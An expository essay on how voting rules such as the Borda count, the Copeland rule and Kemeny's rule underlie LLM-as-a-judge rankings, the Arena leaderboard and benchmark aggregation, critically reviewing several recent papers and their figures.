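Developers also use language models as voters. A model acting as a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers can use these verdicts to rank anything from summaries of an article to whole chatbots. Combining many verdicts into one ranking requires a voting rule, and the usual methods amount to the Borda count or the Copeland rule, though their users seldom describe them that way.

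### From comparisons to a ranking

Fathullah and Gales (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*. The judge compares every pair of the N answers once in each order, making N(N − 1) comparisons. Developers can record both its verdict and the probability it assigns to each possible reply. They then rank the answers by the share of comparisons each one wins, or by its average probability of winning. Asking the judge to score each answer from 1 to 10 would take less computation, but comparisons have agreed better with human judgments.

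Using both orders matters because judges often favour an answer for its position. Averaging an answer's probability of winning over the two orders corrects for this. Suppose a judge compares three answers:

| Pair (x, y) | Probability of x when shown first | Probability of x when shown second | Average p(x,y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| a, c | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| b, c | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

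The averages equal the vote shares in the 100-voter profile. Averaged over its two opponents, a's probability of winning is 0.60, b's is 0.65 and c's is 0.25. These figures are Borda scores per voter divided by the number of opponents, so the Borda count ranks b first. Copeland scoring counts only how many opponents each answer beats, which is 2 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c, so it ranks a first.

In the election, 0.60 was the share of voters who preferred a to b, but here it is one judge's confidence that a is better. As in the election, no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures. If one did, an answer with a higher score would have both a higher average and more wins, so the two rules would agree. So when the rules disagree about a single judge's verdicts, the judge's probabilities are inconsistent.

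### Keeping or rounding the probabilities

Developers can fit a Bradley-Terry model to a judge's probabilities (the soft version) or first round each probability to a win or a loss (the hard version). As with reward models, when the judge compares every pair, the soft version ranks answers in Borda order and the hard version ranks them in Copeland order. The soft Copeland score lies between the two.

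Rounding discards useful information if the judge's confidence reflects real differences in quality. But if the judge is often very confident for no good reason, rounding limits how much any one comparison can distort the ranking.

With several judges, the winner can also depend on whether rounding comes before or after averaging. Suppose two judges put answer a's chance of beating answer b at 55%, and a third puts it at 10%. The average is 40%, so rounding the average makes b the winner. If each judge's probability is rounded first, a wins by two votes to one.

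### A jury of eight models

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on two data sets, using eight open models of at most nine billion parameters as judges. SummEval has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and Topical-Chat has 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The judges compared every pair on four criteria per data set, such as coherence and fluency. The researchers then measured the rank correlation between each resulting ranking and human scores, where 100 means the same order.

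With single judges, the hard version had the higher overall correlation for six of the eight models on each data set. The largest gap was for Mistral-7B on Topical-Chat, 48.4 against 40.4. Because each judge compared every pair, these results favour Copeland order over Borda order for weak judges.

Combining all eight judges reversed the result, as the table shows. The figures for the judge-weighted versions are simple averages over the four criteria.

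| Method, all eight judges | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 45.2 | 54.6 |
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Judge-weighted, soft | 50.5 | 59.8 |
| Judge-weighted, hard | 48.3 | 60.2 |

Qian and colleagues explain that inconsistencies partly cancel when judges are pooled, which makes the probabilities more useful. This is plausible, but the jury results are not a clear comparison of Borda with Copeland. If the researchers rounded each judge's probabilities separately, as the judge-weighted hard version requires, pooling the results gives a Borda count in which each judge casts one vote per pair.

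The researchers also attribute the Bradley-Terry model's advantage over average probabilities to its consistent global ranking. That cannot be the reason when the judges compare every pair, because the soft version then ranks answers by their average probability, and both methods would produce the same ranking from the same data. The difference probably comes from position bias, which the researchers corrected before fitting Bradley-Terry models but apparently not before taking the simple averages.

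A Bradley-Terry model has an advantage when the judge compares only some of the pairs, because it accounts for the strength of each answer's opponents. This matters for large collections. Comparing every pair of the 1,056 stories in one of Fathullah and Gales's data sets, in both orders, would take more than 1.1 million comparisons. Their method repeatedly selects the pair that the current scores are most likely to have in the wrong order, which cut the number of comparisons by about half. But this samples the pairs unevenly, so the final ranking may no longer follow the Borda count.

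The judge-weighted model gives each judge k a parameter t(k), and sets the chance that the judge prefers x to y at

σ((r(x) − r(y)) / t(k))

A one-point lead produces a probability of 0.73 for a judge with t = 1, but only 0.56 for one with t = 4. Training finds the scores and the parameters together, without human labels. The balance argument for reward models also applies here, so the fitted scores rank answers by a weighted Borda count, with each judge's Borda scores weighted by 1/t(k).

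Across the eight judges, these weights correlated strongly with consistency, measured as the absence of cycles (0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat). They correlated less with agreement with humans (0.72 and 0.67). A judge that always preferred the longer answer would never produce a cycle, so it could receive a large weight. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove biases that judges share.

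Their main evidence that judges are inconsistent is the share of triples on which a judge's preferences form a cycle. This share averaged 44% for engagingness on Topical-Chat, though that figure probably includes position bias. If every pair has a single winner, at most eight (40%) of the 20 triples among six replies can form cycles, so the researchers must have counted in some other way. They may have used the probabilities from before the two orders were combined, which would explain the excess because each reply in a pair can then beat the other.

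### Estimating judges' errors

*Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison* (Li, 2025) uses Copeland scores to estimate how often judges make mistakes when the correct ranking is unknown. For each pair, a text gets 1 point if it wins in both presentation orders, −1 if it loses in both, and 0 if the verdict changes with the order. With N texts, a judge that made no mistakes would produce scores of N − 1, N − 3 and so on down to 1 − N. Random errors draw the scores closer together. Li simulates judges with different error rates and chooses the rate that best reproduces the observed scores.

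In the experiment, versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Qwen each judged 100 texts of five kinds: paragraphs of invented words, paragraphs of random English words, advertising slogans, short poems and academic abstracts. The estimated error rates were 20–50% for the two kinds of nonsense and below 20% for the other texts, except for Gemini on slogans and abstracts. Changing the prompt shifted the estimates by more than a third on average.

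These estimates measure how closely a judge's verdicts fit some ranking, even if that ranking is wrong. A judge that consistently preferred the worse poem would have an estimated error rate of zero. The estimates also assume that every comparison is equally error-prone, which fits the data poorly. For ChatGPT on poems, Li estimates an error rate of 13%, which implies that about 23% of verdicts should change when the poems' order is swapped, but 39% did. This is probably because most errors involve poems of similar quality, where they barely affect the overall pattern of scores.

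Li also proves that longer lists make exact scores less reliable. With an error rate of e, the best of N texts gets its correct score only if the judge makes no mistakes in its 2(N − 1) comparisons, which has a probability of

(1 − e)^(2(N − 1))

If a judge errs on 13% of comparisons and compares each pair twice, the chance that all of a text's comparisons are correct is about 33% with five texts and 8% with ten. Li concludes that Copeland rankings from pairwise comparisons do not scale. This is true of exact scores, but a text with the wrong score can still be close to its correct place. With 100 texts and the same error rate, random errors typically move a score by about five points, while the expected gap between the best text and one in the middle is about 73. Good texts in a long list can therefore still be distinguished from average ones, though neighbours are hard to separate.

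### Cycles and fixed opponents

Ranking models by comparing every pair takes many comparisons, so some automatic leaderboards instead rank models by their win rate against a single baseline model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions whose usual baseline is GPT-4-Turbo. For each of four groups of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were not transitive.

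With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4–8% of instructions produced cycles, in which the judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles were most common when all three models were similar in strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21–23%, close to the 25% expected from a judge that tossed a coin for each pair. Position bias affected GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when the order of the answers did not change its verdicts, so position bias was not the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges may apply different criteria to different pairs. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the number of cycles.

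Both judges are now old, and stronger ones may produce fewer cycles. Averaging the results over all the instructions left no cycles among the 20 models.

Rankings still depended on which model was the baseline. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo tied when compared directly. With Llama-3-70B as the baseline, GPT-4o ranked higher, winning 68% of the time to GPT-4-Turbo's 67%. With Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, GPT-4-Turbo ranked higher, by 72% to 68%. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings.

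Ranking answers against a fixed baseline z violates IIA in an extreme way, because the order of x and y depends only on p(x,z) and p(y,z), not on p(x,y). In the table of judge probabilities, b leads a by 0.90 to 0.60 when c is the baseline, although the judge prefers a to b. The method can also violate the Pareto condition. If every judge always prefers both x and y to z, then x and y tie at 100%, even if all the judges prefer x to y.

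Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's probabilities. This amounts to a Borda count, which in effect averages over all possible baselines, so no single opponent determines the ranking. With a correction for answer length, the method raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard of human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. As with any Borda count, the ranking still depends on which models are in the pool.

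### Models ranking one another

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, compared more voting rules on the same ballots. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question, then each ranked all six anonymous answers, including its own. The researchers combined the rankings for each question and measured how well the result agreed with human preferences. The table shows the average correlations on a set of general questions written by GPT-4. Pearson's coefficient measures linear correlation, while Kendall's depends only on how many pairs are in the same order.

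| Rule | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.362 |
| Kendall aggregation | 0.345 | 0.350 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.322 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.348 |
| Average rank | 0.300 | 0.322 |
| Spearman aggregation | 0.289 | 0.328 |
| Hare | −0.151 | −0.237 |

The Kemeny rule did best on Pearson's measure, 0.065 ahead of the Borda count and 0.025 ahead of the Copeland rule. Dodgson's rule did best on Kendall's measure, where Borda was ahead of Copeland. Dodgson's rule ranks alternatives by how few swaps of neighbours on the ballots would make each one the Condorcet winner.

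These differences are too small to establish which rule is best. Correlations varied widely between questions, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 for Pearson's. Several of the rules are also the same rule under different names. With complete rankings, average rank and Spearman aggregation, which minimises squared differences in rank, both produce the Borda order, and Gao and colleagues note that Kendall aggregation is equivalent to Kemeny. Yet Borda, average rank and Spearman aggregation differ by up to 0.026 in Kendall correlation, the same as the gap between Borda and Copeland. Ties are one likely cause, since six voters can easily split three to three.

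Another weakness of the comparison with human preferences is that the human ranking came from a public leaderboard, so it was the same for every question. A model that people prefer overall may not give the best answer to each question. Correlations were much higher when the researchers averaged the Kemeny rankings over all the questions in a data set, reaching 0.941 for school mathematics. Averaging ranks in this way is a Borda count in which each question counts as a voter.

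Models tended to rank their own answers too high. On the general questions, Claude 3 Opus gave itself an average rank of 3.2, while the other models gave it 4.1. Under the Kemeny rule, including these self-rankings moved no model by more than about a third of a place on these questions, since each model casts only one of the six ballots.

### The Borda count under heavy noise

If answers really differ in quality but judges sometimes make mistakes, one can ask which answer is most likely to be the best. In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, Procaccia, Reddi and Shah assume that there is a true ranking, that all rankings are equally likely beforehand, and that each comparison is independently correct with the same probability q > 1/2. Extending work by Peyton Young, they prove that the answer with the highest Borda score is the most likely to be the best when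 q is close enough to 1/2.

Under these assumptions, the likelihood of a ranking is proportional to g^d, where g = (1 − q)/q and d is the number of comparisons that disagree with the ranking. The probability that x is best is proportional to the sum of g^d over every ranking with x first. When q is near one half, g is near 1 and g^d falls almost linearly as d rises, so the sum depends mainly on the average d of those rankings. Across these rankings, each pair that does not include x appears equally often in either order, so such pairs add the same amount to the average whichever answer is first. The average therefore differs between answers only by the number of comparisons each one lost, which is lowest for the Borda winner.

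With more accurate judges, the ranking with the fewest disagreements dominates the sum, so the best guess is the answer at the top of the Kemeny ranking. The 100-voter profile shows both cases. The two rankings with *a* first have 90 and 170 disagreements, an average of 130, and the two with *b* first have 110 and 130, an average of 120. So *b* is more likely to be the best under heavy noise, because its average is lower, and *a* is more likely under light noise, because the ranking with only 90 disagreements puts it first.

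The noise has to be very heavy for b to win. By direct calculation, a wins once q is above about 50.35%. If only ten voters produced the same shares, the threshold would be about 53.5%. Judges so close to guessing would almost never produce the 90% majority for b over c, so the theorem gives little reason to choose b in this profile. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah report that methods based on the Borda score also did well in experiments with more realistic noise, which is better support for using the score in practice.

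The argument also depends on there being a true ranking. This assumption is reasonable for solutions to a mathematics problem, where ranking a wrong answer above a correct one is a mistake, but less reasonable when judges apply different standards. In Li's experiment, the two models whose rankings of slogans were most alike had a rank correlation of only 0.34. Two judges making random errors about one shared ranking of 100 slogans would have a correlation of about 0.7, even with error rates of 40%. The models therefore seem to have had different standards or biases, and the statistical argument for the Borda count does not cover how to weigh one standard against another.

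## Ranking models by public votes and benchmark tasks

The website Arena, launched in 2023 and formerly called LMArena, ranks language models by public votes. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the leaderboard.

Arena turns the votes into scores by fitting a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for influences other than model quality, such as answer style. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from chats with a single model, 10% of which it converts into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, so the fit now includes a term for each bias.

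The leading models often have similar scores. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the site's open-source ranking code, fits scores to about 140,000 votes released in July 2025. The top model has 1,124 points and the tenth has 1,061. If these points follow the usual Elo scale from chess, the top model would beat the tenth about 59% of the time. Second place leads third by less than five points, which implies a vote share of about 50.7%. Arena would need about 16,000 votes on that pair alone to reduce the chance of a wrong majority to 5%. A Copeland ranking of the top models would therefore depend heavily on chance. Bradley-Terry scores are more stable because they combine a model's results against all its opponents.

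### Uneven sampling and missing comparisons

Bradley-Terry scores rank models in the same order as the Borda count when every pair meets equally often, but uneven sampling can change that order. Arena shows new and leading models more often than others. To correct for this, it weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its pair appears, so a pair with 100 votes has the same total weight as one with 1,000. According to Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, this weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the site uses.

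This is broadly right if every pair has enough votes. The fitted scores then approach those from equal sampling, leaving aside the terms for style and other influences. But weights cannot replace missing votes, and a pair of models gets no votes if Arena retires one before adding the other.

Suppose a, b and c in the 100-voter profile are models, and c is removed before a is added, so voters never compare the two. The fit then ranks a first instead of b, as it did for the reward model trained on almost no comparisons between a and c. No choice of weights can change this ranking.

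Weighting also makes the scores less precise, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, because a few votes on a rare pair can count as much as thousands on a common one. If the Bradley-Terry model described voters correctly, there would be no reason to accept this loss of precision, since any mix of comparisons that connected all the models would give the same scores in the long run. Real preferences do not fit Bradley-Terry, so the long-run scores depend on the weights.

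### Two electorates with the same vote shares

Pairwise vote shares do not show how each person's preferences fit together, even when every pair has plenty of votes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, illustrate this with six models, a to f, and two populations of users. In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and 40% rank them in exactly the reverse order. In the second, 10% of users hold each of these rankings:

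| | |
|---|---|
| a, b, c, f, d, e | a, d, e, f, c, b |
| c, b, d, f, e, a | a, d, e, f, b, c |
| c, d, a, f, b, e | b, c, e, f, a, d |
| a, e, b, f, d, c | b, c, e, f, d, a |
| b, e, d, f, a, c | a, c, d, f, e, b |

In both populations, the alphabetically earlier model wins each of the 15 comparisons with 60% of the vote. The Borda scores per user fall from 3.0 for a to 2.0 for f, and the Copeland scores fall from 5 to 0, so both rules rank the models alphabetically, as do Bradley-Terry scores. Any rule that uses only pairwise vote shares, including Kemeny's rule, maximal lotteries and the soft Copeland score, gives the same result for both populations.

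Yet the top three models, a, b and c, suit the second population much better than the first. Every user in the second population has one of them as a favourite. In the first, 40% of users rank all three last and their favourite is f, the model at the bottom of the leaderboard, so they would not find a model they liked by trying only the top three.

### Representing minorities

Haghtalab and colleagues propose that leaderboards satisfy a condition called local stability. The top k models are locally stable if, for every model outside the top k, at most 1/k of users prefer it to all k of them. In the first population, the alphabetical ranking fails because 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, which is above the 33% limit for a top three. Moving f to second place solves the problem, because every user's favourite is then in the top two.

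Local stability cannot replace the Borda count or the Copeland rule, because it doesn't constrain which model comes first. When k is 1, the limit is 100%, so any model can come first, even one that every voter ranks below some other model. In the 100-voter profile, the ranking c, a, b is locally stable for every k, although 90 voters prefer b to c.

Haghtalab and colleagues choose k models in rounds. Each round adds a small set of models that suits many of the users still unsatisfied after earlier rounds. The method requires several comparisons from the same person, whereas Arena's fit pools individual votes. To produce a full ranking, the method chooses sets of one, two, four, eight and more models, and places the new members of each set below the models already ranked. A simpler version adds one model at a time but has no strong guarantee.

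The main theorem guarantees, with high probability, that for any model left out of a list of k, at most about 16/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. This bound is informative only when k is greater than 16, because otherwise 16/k is at least 100%. The bound for the full ranking is four times looser, so it guarantees nothing about the top 64 places. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

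Haghtalab and colleagues used the votes released in July 2025 to simulate users. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry ranking of 20 leading models to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and gave each simulated user the ranking from one category with some random variation. Every simulated user compared every pair of models, which made the overall Bradley-Terry ranking exactly a Borda count. This ranking violated local stability in the top four and the top five when variation between users was low, only in the top five when it was moderate, and in neither when it was high. Both new methods produced stable rankings in every case.

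The detailed results suggest that the Borda ranking failed local stability because it put an early preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sixth, although this model was the favourite in two categories with 30% of the simulated users. The second choices in these categories were the two models that the Borda count ranked first and second. Local stability treats such users as unrepresented even if they lose very little, so this violation is much less serious than the exclusion of f in the six-model example.

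The new methods also require more from users. In sample runs, the median user had to make 24 comparisons with the version that has guarantees. The simpler version reduced that to five but needed about 74,000 users instead of 39,000. Both use earlier votes to select which models to show next, so Arena could not apply them to the votes it already has. They also assume that each user has one fixed ranking, although someone may prefer one model for code and another for poetry.

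### Private variants and false votes

Developers can improve their ranking by testing several variants of a model and releasing the one that scores best. Arena lets them test unreleased variants under anonymous labels, and reports each score privately after at least 1,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises this practice.

Part of the advantage is luck. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score on the Elo scale has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tests ten equally good variants this way, the highest score will be about 17 points too high on average. In the July 2025 example, 12 points separated fourth place from ninth.

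When Arena has tested a model before release, it labels the model's score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes should reduce the part of the advantage due to luck, but a variant chosen because it appeals to Arena's voters will still appeal to them. LMArena has defended pre-release testing by saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is "a positive thing". That defence is reasonable if the site's voters resemble the people who will use the model and can recognise a good answer.

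Similar variants that stay on the leaderboard can also distort the scores of other models. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the Elo system, which is based on the Bradley-Terry model. Player A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, the fitted ratings imply that A beats C only 63% of the time.

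Votes may also be dishonest. Min and colleagues found in 2025 that a few hundred false votes could change the top rankings on Chatbot Arena, the site's original name. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* reports that deleting 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model came first.

The second result describes a worst case, because the method searches for the votes whose removal matters most. Removing the same number of votes at random would rarely have this effect. The finding suggests that the leading models were almost tied, which is a reason not to read much into first place. Arena now shows a range of possible ranks beside each model's exact rank, based on the confidence intervals of the scores. These intervals reflect random sampling but do not account for deliberately false votes.

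In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026 it started applying its other filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly. The changelog does not describe either step as a response to the studies. Switching to the Copeland rule would not solve the problem, because a few votes can still shift a whole point between two nearly tied models.

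### Benchmark tasks as voters

Benchmarks score models on fixed tasks. To combine the results, Lanctot and colleagues proposed treating each task as a voter that ranks the models by their scores on it. This avoids averaging scores measured in different units, such as seconds and percentages, but it counts a tiny lead on a task as much as a huge one. The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks, since adding a second, nearly identical coding test gives coding another vote.

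One study applied nine voting rules to several sets of results, including those of eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games and 25 language models on eight tasks such as using a database and shopping online. Both of these sets had a Condorcet winner, Rainbow for the Atari games and GPT-4 for the language tasks, and all nine rules ranked it first. The Borda count and the Copeland rule produced the same full Atari ranking. Only one program, A3C, changed its position relative to the others, from second under plurality voting to fifth under Borda and Copeland.

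The rules differed more on Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. The data contained 31,049 games among 52,958 people, and each game counted as a vote ranking its players. The researchers fitted rankings to most of the games and used them to predict the order of players in the rest. The Copeland rule made the fewest errors, while the Borda count did worse than Elo.

This is weak evidence against the Borda count as a principle, because almost no pairs of players had met and a total of Borda points favors players who played more games. Dividing each player's points by the number of opponents faced would remove that advantage but would not account for how strong those opponents were.

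### How a weak model can change the leader

Adding a weak model to a benchmark can reverse the order of two leaders under the Borda count, as a profile from *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) shows. Suppose three models finish in the order A, B, C on two of five tasks and in the order C, A, B on the other three. Model B does worse than A on every task and worse than C on three of the five.

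| Rule | Scores without B | Scores with B |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C 3, A 2 | A 7, C 6, B 2 |
| Copeland rule | C 1, A 0 | C 2, A 1, B 0 |

Under the Borda count, adding B gives A five points, one for each task, but gives C only three. C originally led by one point, so A overtakes it. A model that lost to both leaders on every task would give each of them five points and could not change their order. A model that is weak overall can change the order if it does better against one leader than the other, as B does here by performing like a slightly worse version of A.

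The Copeland rule avoids the reversal because B loses to both leaders on a majority of tasks, so each leader gains one point. Adding any other model that loses to both would also leave their order unchanged. If the new model beats one leader and loses to the other, the Copeland order can change too. For example, if B had beaten C on three tasks instead of two, all three models would have tied with one win each.

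Maskin's argument that gaps on a ballot indicate strength of preference is less convincing for benchmarks, which record actual scores. If model A leads model C by half a percentage point on a task, that lead is no more important when model B scores between them.

### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Soft Condorcet Optimization gives each model a rating and adjusts the ratings to reduce disagreement with the votes or tasks. Its loss is the same as the soft Kemeny loss that An, Nakshbandi and Du later proposed for reward models, where τ again sets the amount of smoothing.

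Despite the similar names, the method differs from soft Copeland scoring because it approximates Kemeny's rule. In the earlier five-way contest, minimizing its loss with little smoothing ranks the Kemeny winner, e, first, while a steep enough soft Copeland score elects a.

Lanctot and colleagues prove that the ratings with the lowest loss give a Condorcet winner the highest rating allowed, but too much smoothing can give another model the same rating. In the 100-voter profile with ratings from 0 to 100, a and b both get 100 when τ is 50. Their tests on election data used τ values of 0.5 and 1, which are too small to produce this tie.

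Those tests covered 12,680 collections of rankings from PrefLib, a public archive. For the 865 with at most ten alternatives, the researchers could compare the results with exact Kemeny rankings. On average, between 0 and 4.3% of pairs were in the wrong order, depending on the number of alternatives. The highest average was for six alternatives, and it amounts to less than one of the 15 pairs. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked it first in at least 92% of cases with up to 500 alternatives, but in only 56% of larger ones. The theorem applies only to the lowest possible loss, which gradient descent does not always find.

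The method did best when many comparisons were missing, as they often are on leaderboards. In simulated tournaments among 20 players, it recovered the true order more accurately than Elo and the voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, when at least 59% of pairs had not played each other. But each simulated player had a single true level of skill, so with complete data and little noise all these rules would give nearly the same ranking. The test measures how accurately the rules rank players when results are missing, but it doesn't show which rule is best when voters or tasks disagree.

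On the Diplomacy games, Soft Condorcet Optimization misordered an average of 8.10 of the 21 pairs of players in each test game, compared with 8.34 for both Elo and the Copeland rule. Guessing would give 10.5. The 8.10 was the lowest test error during training, and the error rose afterwards, so the figure slightly overstates the method's accuracy. A second version, which penalises a player's distance from the correct place as well as the wrong order, lowered the average to 8.05. But this version does not always put a Condorcet winner first, and in the five-task example it ranks A above C.
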